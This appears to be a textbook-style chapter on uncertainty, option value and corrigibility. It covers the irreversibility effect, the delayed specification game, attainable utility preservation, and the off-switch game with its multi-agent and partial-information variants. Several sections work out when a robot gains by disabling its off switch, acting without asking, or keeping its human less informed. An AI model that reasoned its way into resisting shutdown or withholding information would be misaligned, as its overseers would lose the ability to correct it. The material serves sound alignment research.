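In the meadow example, an agent who expects to learn should keep more options open, but this isn't true of every decision. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when it is. An agent makes a choice x, observes a signal, and makes another choice before the remaining uncertainty is resolved. Epstein compares two such agents with the same prior, one of which expects a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense.

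The intuition is correct if the first choice is all or nothing. An action that fixes everything afterwards has the same expected value however good the signal is, while better information can only raise the value of waiting. So if waiting is best with a poor signal, it is still best with a better one.

When x can vary by degrees, the answer depends on J(x, b), the best expected value the agent can achieve later, given x and its posterior b. Epstein's theorem concerns the slope of J in x, which measures how much a small increase in x would raise that value.

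1. If the slope is a convex function of b, better information never lowers the best x.
2. If the slope is concave in b, better information never raises it.
3. If the slope is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signals.

A more informative signal spreads the possible posteriors farther apart, which raises the average of a convex function. In the meadow, let b be the probability of R₂. In year two, empty land has an advantage over built land of max(0, 7b − 4), which is convex in b. At b = 0.5, the advantage is 0. If the robot learns the truth from there, b becomes 0 or 1, and the average advantage is 1.5.

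Epstein's own example is a planner who can pave farmland to make highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. There too, more information leads the planner to pave less in the first period, but only if it helps distinguish a message that would lead the planner to pave more in the second period from one that would not. Confusing two messages that would both lead to more paving has no effect on the first-period decision.

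The savings problem is an exception. A consumer divides a fixed sum among three periods without knowing what return money saved in the second period will earn. Although spending is irreversible, a consumer who will learn the return in advance may not save more at first. Suppose the return multiplies money by 4 or by ¼ with equal probability, and money saved in the first period earns nothing.

| Value of consuming c in a period | Share saved at first, without learning | Share saved at first, with learning |
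|---|---|---|
| √c | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| −1/c | 71.1% | 70.3% |

If the value of consuming c is √c, the consumer saves more to take advantage of good news. If it is −1/c, low consumption in any period is so bad that the consumer mainly wants to spread consumption evenly. Advance notice helps the consumer divide the remaining money, so a smaller reserve is enough. Epstein shows that if the value is log c, the two effects cancel and learning makes no difference to initial savings.

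This exception matters for agents with uncertain objectives. The consumer adds up value over time, just as an agent in a Markov decision process adds up rewards. Since −1/(zc) equals (1/z) × (−1/c), not knowing the return z is mathematically the same as not knowing how much the last period's consumption counts. So if a robot manages a budget for Alice and expects her to say later how much she cares about next year, it might sensibly spend more now.

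Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think such exceptions are rare. They dispute another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after it has learned more. Better information can raise or lower the order for machines. Narain and colleagues reply that either a large or a small order can be the more flexible one. A small stock of machines leaves the firm with the widest range of possible output if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't. By this measure, the firm always moves towards flexibility when it expects to learn. Both sides predict the same orders, so they disagree largely about what "flexible" means.

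Narain and colleagues accept that the savings problem is a real violation, which in their simulations came from an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods rather than from a dislike of risk. A later abstract, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, states that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. The meadow example meets this condition, because Alice's answer is worth 1.5 to a robot that has waited and 0 to one that has built.

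### A robot that will learn its objective later

Turner and colleagues applied this reasoning to agents with uncertain reward functions. Their delayed specification game is an assistance game in which the human tells the robot the whole reward function at a random time. The robot learns nothing about the function before then and cannot affect the timing. They compare the robot to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where many likely customers are easy to reach.

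After time t the robot simply follows the best policy for the reward function it has learned. Their Theorem 2.7 concerns what it should do before that. Leaving out a constant factor, the expected return of a policy is

E[ Σ_{i<t} γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ × E_R[V*_R(sₜ)] ]

where V*_R(s) is the best return the robot could achieve from state s if R were correct. The formula follows in three steps.

1. Split the return at time t into what the robot earns before and after Alice speaks.
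2. Before t, nothing the robot sees depends on R, so the averaging theorem applies and R̄ can stand in for the candidates.
3. After t, the robot knows R and does the best it can for it. Its value is the average of the best returns for the candidates, which is usually higher than the best return for their average.

The paper expresses the later part through POWER, the average best return from a state, excluding the reward for the state itself, multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ to put it on the scale of a reward per step. The robot balances average reward now against the POWER it will have when it learns its objective. POWER measures how well the robot could do, not how many options it has, so a kitchen with a single dish worth 11 under both candidate objectives would be better than one with fish and mushrooms, where the robot could earn only 10.

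As the expected time until correction grows without limit, the POWER term vanishes and the robot can't do better than maximize average reward, R̄. At the other extreme, if Alice speaks before the robot acts, it never has to act without knowing the true objective. The theorem also implies that the robot maximizes only its ability to pursue the true objective later if R̄ is the same in every state, and only R̄ if POWER is the same in every state.

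Theorem 2.9 considers a human who has the same probability p of revealing the reward function at every step. This is the natural assumption for a designer who knows only the average waiting time, 1/p. The robot's best policy until then is the one that maximizes a single reward function,

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E_R[V*_R(s)]

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ instead of γ. This turns a partially observable problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve. The designer still has to work out the best return for each candidate, so R′ takes more work to compute than R̄.

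Suppose the meadow lasts forever, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the cabins can't be removed. Once built, the cabins are worth a total of 40 under R₁ and −30 under R₂, or 5 on average. Starting from the empty meadow, a robot that knew the true reward function would build under R₁ and do nothing under R₂. Under R₁ it would have the cabins one step later, for a value of 0.9 × 40 = 36. Under R₂ it would get 0, so its average value is 18.

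| Chance per step that Alice speaks (p) | R′ of the empty meadow | R′ of the cabins | Best choice until she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Build |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.59 | Build |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.725 | Wait |

The robot should wait if p is above 1/27, meaning it expects to hear from Alice within 27 steps. The threshold was one in three in the two-year version. It is much lower here because a mistake lasts forever.

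Until Alice speaks, this uncertain robot behaves the same as one that is certain of R′ and uses the lower discount factor. Once Alice says she wants the cabins, the uncertain robot builds them, while the robot certain of R′ keeps protecting the empty meadow.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues wanted to explain an existing method for avoiding side effects, attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It starts from a reward function that the designer has written down, R_env, and subtracts a penalty for changing how well the robot could pursue other goals:

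R_AUP(s, a) = R_env(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return for auxiliary goal i after action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, so the method does not need to guess what Alice wants. The theory is that an action that ruins many random goals would probably ruin hers too.

The exact solution to the delayed specification game can take a similar form, with R̄ in place of R_env and a penalty for losing ability relative to some baseline, such as doing nothing. In the game, the penalty has weight p/(1 − p), so it disappears if nobody will ever correct the robot, whereas an AUP designer picks λ by hand. The game's solution also includes a reward for gains in ability, while AUP penalizes gains and losses alike. Turner and colleagues do not claim to have derived AUP from the game, and they describe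 some of its design choices as more of an art than a science.

Their experiments from 2022 used two grids small enough to solve exactly. In one, a robot taking the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays. In the other, a person paces back and forth in the robot's way. An ordinary robot maximized the visible reward, which was 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere. An AUP robot maximized the same reward minus a penalty based on 20 random goals. After ten steps, the experimenters revealed a different "true" objective that neither robot had seen, and scored each robot by its return so far plus the best return still available. The table gives the AUP robot's score minus the ordinary robot's.

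| True objective | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random reward functions, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The AUP robot scored higher for 78 percent of the random objectives in the crate world but only 49 percent in the other world, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Its large lead on the third line is unsurprising, since the designers of AUP had these side effects in mind. The lead is so large mostly because of the discount factor of 0.996, at which a penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500. On the last line, where the true objective turned out to reward the side effect, the AUP robot had lost little by holding back, because it could still cause the side effect after step ten.

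Another test weakens the case that protecting options produced this behavior. Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that by their formula the robot lost reward for gaining ability and earned reward for losing it, yet it behaved exactly as before. Because both penalties led to the same path in these grids, the results don't show which one a designer should use. Turner and colleagues leave larger environments to future work, and note that a formula for the behavior we want doesn't show how to train a system to have it.

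### Which options to keep open

An agent can't protect every option, because nearly every useful action uses something up. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that AUP discourages whole plans with a large impact, including plans that the robot could safely begin. They would rather have it start, pause just before the step that destroys an option, and find out more about what people want. Their version therefore plans with ordinary rewards and applies the penalty only when choosing the next action:

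choose a to maximize Q(s, a) − λ × E_R[max(Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, a), 0)]

This penalty counts only losses of ability, not gains.

One test uses a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. One source of evidence suggests that Alice wants only cake, and the other suggests that she wants only toast. The robot should make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop.

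The right stopping point depends on which reward functions the robot still considers possible. In another test, one source gave cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, the other gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. If at least one source is entirely right, Alice wants cake or toast, and the robot should make dough. But each source might be wrong about the dish it rates highest. Alice might then want only pasta, and the robot should save the flour. Methods that allowed for separate mistakes in each source saved the flour, while methods that relied on whatever the sources agreed on did not. No method could act correctly under both assumptions, because they call for opposite actions.

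The robot's prior thus determines which options it protects, even when the penalty looks neutral. The penalty also doesn't depend on how likely the robot is to learn more. With λ at 1, as in most of these tests, a robot that stopped at dough would stop there even if nobody would ever tell it more. Under the averaging theorem, it should choose cake or toast in that case, since an option has no value to a robot that will never know when to use it. Designers who use such a penalty should set λ according to how likely feedback is.

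### Keeping options open from people

The robot in Turner and colleagues' model protects its own options. They warn that in a world shared with people, an agent that tries to stay able to pursue many objectives may prevent those people from correcting it. It might also wander too far away for them to reach. The model excludes these problems by assuming that Alice's message arrives at a time the robot can't influence.

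Suppose Alice could also switch the robot off for good, and being off had a value of 0 to the robot under both candidates. The empty meadow is worth 18 to a robot that has just learned her preference, so the calculation that made it wait before building would also give it a reason to avoid the switch. Learning Alice's preference would still be valuable to the robot, as long as she did not turn it off afterwards. AUP's penalty on gains might limit how much control the robot acquires, but the exact solution to the game has no such limit.

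## A human who can stop the agent: the off-switch game

At the meadow, Alice's robot had a reason to avoid her off switch, because being off was worth 0 and staying on was worth 18. That calculation treated being switched off like a power cut, which can happen whatever Alice wants. But people usually switch a machine off for a reason. If Alice stops the robot only when it is about to do something she would dislike, her decision is evidence about its objective, and the robot may do better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to work out when it does.

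### The game

The robot is considering one action, such as booking Alice an expensive hotel. The action is worth U to Alice, and doing nothing is worth 0. Alice knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options.

1. Act without giving Alice a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch.
2. Propose the action and wait. Alice then switches the robot off or lets it go ahead.
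3. Switch itself off.

Alice and the robot receive the same payoff.

| Robot's move | Payoff if Alice would stop it | Payoff if Alice would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is a form of deference, because the robot lets Alice make a decision it could have made alone. In the game, a robot that sabotages its switch is equivalent to one that acts too quickly for Alice to react.

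Let π(U) be the probability that Alice allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. Without Alice, the robot could get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so its incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

The hotel is Stuart Russell's example, which Neth (2025) discusses in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Alice allows the booking exactly when she would like the hotel, she does so with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

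### A human who makes no mistakes

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper assumes that Alice is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Under this assumption, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0.

1. When the robot waits, it gets U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth G = E[max(U, 0)], the expected gain from good outcomes.
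2. Let L = E[max(−U, 0)] be the expected loss from bad outcomes. Acting is worth G − L.
3. Waiting beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so Δ = min(G, L).

For the hotel, G is 18 and L is 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to the result that free information never has negative value. The theorem is stronger in one respect, because waiting yields the better of U and 0 for every possible value of U, so a robot that judges actions by their worst outcome would also have no reason to bypass Alice. Neth objects that some risk-averse agents refuse free information because they give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them. This objection applies only if Alice's answer can mislead, which this theorem rules out.

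The robot has a reason to defer only if it is unsure whether the action is better than doing nothing. If the hotel were certain to be worth between 20 and 60, L would be 0 and the robot would gain nothing by asking, even though the hotel's exact value would still be uncertain.

A normal distribution always leaves some doubt of this kind. If the robot's belief about U has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then with a rational human

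Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 cuts the incentive almost a hundredfold. All four robots still wait, but if each question annoyed Alice by just 0.01, the most confident robot would stop asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) lists three assumptions behind the result: asking the human has no downside, the human is rational, and the game lasts only one round. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction.

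### A robot that is certain, and a switch pressed at random

Corollary 1 concerns a robot that is certain of U. If U is positive, acting gives the robot U and waiting gives it π(U) × U, so Δ = −U(1 − π(U)). If U is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, which gives it 0, so Δ = Uπ(U). (The off-switch paper swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can be above 0, and each equals 0 only if Alice is certain to make the right decision. A robot that is certain of U therefore never gains by waiting, and it loses in expectation if Alice might make a mistake.

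Suppose an action is worth 3 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3, so its average value is 0.6. If Alice is rational, a robot that is uncertain of the value expects 2.1 from waiting for her decision and 0.6 from acting. A robot that is certain the value is 0.6 expects 0.6 from both, so it might wait, but a tiny annoyance from waiting or a small risk of error would make it act. The averaging theorem does not apply here because Alice's decision is an informative observation.

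If Alice's decision carries no information about U, the uncertain robot has no reason to defer either. Suppose she decides at random, so that the action goes ahead with the same probability p whatever U is. Waiting is then worth pE[U], which lies between 0 (the value of switching off) and E[U] (the value of acting), so it can't exceed the better of the two. In the example above, waiting for a coin toss is worth 0.3 and acting is worth 0.6, so the robot would rather bypass the switch, even though it is as unsure about its objective as before.

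Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of lightning. A robot that expected to do some good would have reason to protect its off switch from lightning while still letting a competent human use it. How the robot models the person at the switch therefore matters as much as its uncertainty about the objective.

### How much human error the robot tolerates

Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgment and a coin toss. Suppose Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth (1 − e)G − eL. For the action worth 3 or −5, this is

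(1 − e) × 2.1 − e × 1.5 = 2.1 − 3.6e

Acting is worth 0.6, so the robot defers as long as e is below 1.5/3.6, or about 42 percent. In general, it defers when e is below min(G, L)/(G + L), which is at most one half.

| Robot's belief about U | G | L | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with probability 0.7, −5 with probability 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
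| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The last row is Neth's main example, in which the robot is 90 percent confident that Alice would like the hotel. If Alice never gave a wrong answer, the robot would still ask her, since waiting is worth 40.5 and booking is worth 40. But if she answers wrongly more than about 1.2 percent of the time, it books without asking. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, we can construct a robot confident enough to bypass her.

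To see why, suppose Alice errs 2 percent of the time and has just refused the booking. The probability that she would dislike the hotel and refuses correctly is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the probability that she would like it and refuses by mistake is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Given her refusal, the probability that she would like the hotel is therefore about 16 percent. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 if she did not, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average.

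This reasoning holds for any belief and any human. Waiting beats acting by

−P(Alice refuses) × E[U | Alice refuses]

so a robot that would otherwise act defers only if it would agree to stop after hearing the refusal. Neth uses the hotel to separate deference from learning. The robot would never pay to avoid hearing Alice's answer. But if it were free to ignore the answer, it would listen and then book anyway. The value-of-information theorem protects Alice's chance to speak, which is much less than a working off switch.

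The error rate a robot tolerates also depends on the scale of the candidate reward functions. If we halve every number in the candidate under which the action is worth −5, L falls to 0.75 and the limit drops from 42 to 26 percent, even though Alice's preferences under that candidate don't change. This problem doesn't arise with a perfect human, because rescaling a candidate can't change which actions Alice would stop.

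### When Alice errs less on important decisions

A constant error rate is unrealistic, since people usually notice a disaster more reliably than a minor inconvenience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use the exponential model of human choice, in which

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β is 1/α in the version of the model that described Alice's route around the vase, so a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is normal, Theorem 2 gives

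Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly Alice becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. For a positive mean, the derivation is as follows.

1. The robot would otherwise act, so Δ = E[Uπ(U)] − μ.
2. A standard identity for normal distributions gives E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)].
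3. Substituting this gives Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that Alice presses the switch.

The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if the same number of interruptions came at random. The other term is what it gains because Alice's interruptions depend on U. If her choices do not respond to U, the slope is 0 and only the loss is left. The theorem covers any human policy with a slope, including ones that do not follow the exponential model.

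For the exponential model, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simpler test. The robot defers exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the robot defers when β is at most 2. At that limit, Alice would allow an action worth −1 about 38 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.125, and she would allow the same action about once in 3,000 times. For a given mean, the limit is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation reduces the noise the robot will accept in Alice's choices to a quarter.

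Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to humans. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's needs are clear and the toddler's judgment is poor. A designer who wants the car to stop whenever any passenger asks would have to get that behavior from something other than the car's uncertainty about the objective.

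### Different kinds of mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of normal beliefs and exponential choice. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Five numbers then determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Waiting is worth

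P(good) × P(correct | good) × E[U | good] + P(bad) × P(wrong | bad) × E[U | bad]

Their main theorem has a misprint in the last part, where it uses the probability of a correct decision about a bad action. The formula in the proof is correct.

The robot's choice can depend heavily on which kind of mistake Alice makes, and a single figure for her accuracy would hide the difference. For the action worth 3 or −5, let e₁ be the probability that Alice stops a good action and e₂ the probability that she allows a bad one. The robot defers if 2.1e₁ + 1.5e₂ is below 1.5. If Alice never allows a bad action, the robot will wait for her even when she stops up to 71 percent of the good ones. It will also wait if she catches only a few bad actions, as long as she never stops a good one.

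The five numbers are enough only if Alice's chance of a mistake does not depend on how much is at stake, both among good actions and among bad ones. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5, and she allows every action worth 5 but only half of those worth 1. She decides correctly 75 percent of the time, so the formula gives good actions a value of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Their actual value when the robot waits is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.75. The formula therefore underestimates the value of deferring to people who make most of their mistakes on minor matters.

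### When the robot knows things that the human does not

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. The human is still perfectly rational, asking her for feedback carries no penalty, and both players receive the same payoff. Even so, the best pair of policies may require the robot to act without asking.

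In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a program that may be legacy or modern code, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the program, and not running it is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
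|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, a human with version 1.0 stops it because, given what she knows, the program is worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 lets it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the pair also gains 3 when the code is legacy and the human has version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, the highest they can achieve.

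The human's refusal on version 1.0 is sensible given what she knows, but it also blocks legacy code, which would have been worth 3 to her. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies if the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, and that never deferring is among the best if the human's observations add nothing to what the robot knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game is an example of the first case, since Alice knows U and the robot sees nothing that she doesn't.

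Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks before running the code if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the robot does best to run one type of code immediately and ask only about the other. She can then infer from the question which type of code the robot has. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Since she is better off when the robot asks less, the number of times it asks is a poor measure of how well it serves her.

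Communication has similar effects. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. A limited channel may reduce human control. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra possible message turns a robot that always defers into one that almost never does. They also consider a human who draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving this human more information can lower the shared payoff, so the robot could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

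*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, by Tong (2026), describes a related failure, in which a robot doesn't ask the human because it expects her to allow the action anyway. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She believes the shelf has a 0.3 probability of being faulty, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf collapses.

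If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would step in, and the pair would gain 96 on average compared with never asking. This robot is uncertain about what the operator values, and she would decide correctly if she knew about the bracket, but they lack a shared understanding of what a question means. The example also depends on the robot being unable to cancel the retrieval on its own, unlike the robot in the original off-switch game.

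### Learning from Alice's choices before the game

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add an earlier stage in which the human sends the robot a list of her choices. In one example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate how much she likes each recipe, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to the best one she knows, or leave the choice to her.

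The results match the original ones. If the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If her choices are noisy and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal. If her choices are noisy and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how the noise compares with the uncertainty that remains after learning. When sending a message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain bypasses even a rational human, because the penalty breaks the tie between deferring to her and bypassing her.

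Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only the single best-fitting utility function never deferred. Three robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and they made similar decisions, so a rough estimate of uncertainty seems to be enough here. The simulations illustrate Corollary 1 more than they test it, since a robot with a single estimate behaves as though it were certain. Shah and colleagues' vase robot also plans for one best-fitting reward function, so it would have no reason to defer to a fallible Alice, however little evidence it had.

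Some apparent mistakes come from the way people have to answer. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers a human who can't rank two options, perhaps because one is cheaper and the other kinder. If the robot's designers force her to pick one, she may pick differently on another day. The robot then has evidence that her choices are noisy, so it has less reason to defer to her. Developers of language models commonly collect forced comparisons like these. Letting people say they can't compare the options would keep their indecision from being mistaken for error.

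### Two robots and one human

Two agents may not both defer to a human, even if each would defer on its own. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a company with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own AI agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager follows the exponential model with β = 1, so an agent on its own defers if the mean is from −0.5 to 0.5. Since 0.48 is just inside that range, each agent would defer if the other were off.

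If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the value of one plus 0.6 times the value of the other. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. If neither agent randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. The agents have the same ultimate payoff, so they conflict only because their beliefs differ.

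If the values of the two campaigns added up, each agent would defer regardless of what the other did. Agrawal and colleagues show that even a small departure from additivity can remove this protection. Both agents in their example are close to the point at which they would stop deferring anyway, so the example shows that the failure is possible, but not how large it would usually be.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict and can each ask a human for supervision. Unlike in the single-robot case, for some beliefs an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. A designer therefore can't assume that a result about one robot and one human will hold when each robot also has to anticipate the other's actions.

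### How uncertain the designer should make the robot

In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced. The robot served customers with different preferences and got a noisy hint about what each one wanted. The designer could make it more uncertain than the evidence justified by having it treat the hints as noisier than they were. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

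In this example, the action is again worth 3 or −5, and Alice errs 25 percent of the time. The table shows what the robot achieves with an accurate belief and with a mistaken one.

| Correct probability that the action is good | Robot's probability | Robot's choice | Expected value | Expected value with an accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Wait | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Act | 0.6 | 1.2 |

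The robot with exaggerated doubts asks Alice even in cases where her mistakes do more harm than her corrections do good. The overconfident robot acts without asking her when it should have asked. If Alice never made mistakes, exaggerated doubts would do no harm in this example, because asking her would always be best.

When the robot has several actions to choose from, exaggerating its uncertainty can do damage even if Alice makes no mistakes. Suppose she hints that she would like mushrooms, but the robot treats the hint as almost pure noise and proposes fish, which most people prefer. She can use the off switch to veto the fish, but not to ask for mushrooms. In the simulations, strengthening the robot's incentive to wait lost more value when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a designer should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately,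 because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

Requiring an accurate prior is demanding, because the prior now determines whether the robot will let Alice stop it. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the design. Designers turned to uncertain objectives because they could not write down the right reward function, and the right prior over reward functions may be just as hard to write down. A robot with a reasonable prior behaves well when it overrules a toddler, but with an unreasonable prior, the same calculation could lead it to carry out a plan against climate change without asking anyone, even if the plan permanently turns the sky orange (another of Russell's examples).

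MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Carey's reply to the off-switch game, makes a similar objection. It argues that a system should follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, it should be enough that the designers built one small, verified module correctly, even if parts of the prior or reward model are wrong.

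## Acting alongside a human over many steps

In the off-switch game, Alice gives the robot information only once, by stopping it or letting it act. Over a longer task, anything she does can be informative. If she takes a bowl of cherries out of the fridge, her robot learns something about what she wants to bake, even if she isn't trying to tell it anything.

### How ordinary actions become observations

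At each step of an assistance game, the human takes an action aᴴ and the robot takes an action aᴿ. Both then receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but only the human knows θ. Together they try to maximize

E[ Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, aᴴ_t, aᴿ_t; θ) ]

The human's policy π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) depends on θ. The robot's policy can depend only on what has happened so far. When the robot sees the human act, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

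b′(θ) ∝ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) × b(θ)

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie. She takes out the cherries with probability 0.6 if she wants cherry pie, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, because she might just want a snack. Seeing her take them out raises the robot's probability that she wants cherry pie from one third to 0.75. But if each of her actions is equally likely whichever pie she wants, the averaging theorem applies even though she is working next to the robot.

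Turner and colleagues' delayed specification game is the opposite extreme, because the human reveals everything at once. Most assistance games fall in between, and the human gives many small clues. Alice can also choose an action partly for what it will teach the robot. Researchers call such actions pedagogic, and call a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions as deliberate signals.

### Learning first or learning while helping

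*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a paper led by Rohin Shah, compares optimal play in an assistance game with a two-module design. The first module infers what the human wants, as a probability distribution over reward functions, and the second maximizes expected reward under that distribution. Because the second module receives no further feedback about θ, it behaves as if it were certain that R̄ is the true reward function.

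On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explains the difference with a robot that has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office. It can't reach her and doesn't know which of three fillings she wants, but all three pies need the same crust. Suppose the right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 2, and each hour's delay multiplies the value by 0.9. The crust and the filling take an hour each, and Alice gets home after one hour. The best plan is to make the crust while she is out, ask her which filling she wants when she gets home, and then make that filling.

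1. Make the crust, which every candidate reward function requires.
2. When Alice gets home, ask her which filling she wants.
3. Add that filling, for a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.10.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, then guess the filling | 2 hours | 3.78 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then make the whole pie | 3 hours | 7.29 |
| Make the crust, ask her, then add the filling | 2 hours | 8.10 |

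A robot certain of R̄ values every pie at 4.67, so it follows the plan in the top row and never asks. A robot that must finish learning before it starts work follows the plan in the middle row. Only a robot that plans its work and learning together can follow the best plan, because that plan includes a question whose answer determines a later step.

The robot certain of R̄ also starts with the crust, so making the crust early doesn't prove that a robot is uncertain. The two robots would differ in the first hour if there were flour for only one crust and they could make a special cherry crust, which would raise the value of a cherry pie to 11 but be unsuitable for the other fillings. Cherry pie would then be worth 5 on average, so the robot certain of R̄ would make the cherry crust. The assistive robot would still make the plain crust and expect 8.10, compared with 4.05 for the cherry crust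 and 7.53 for waiting until Alice is home.

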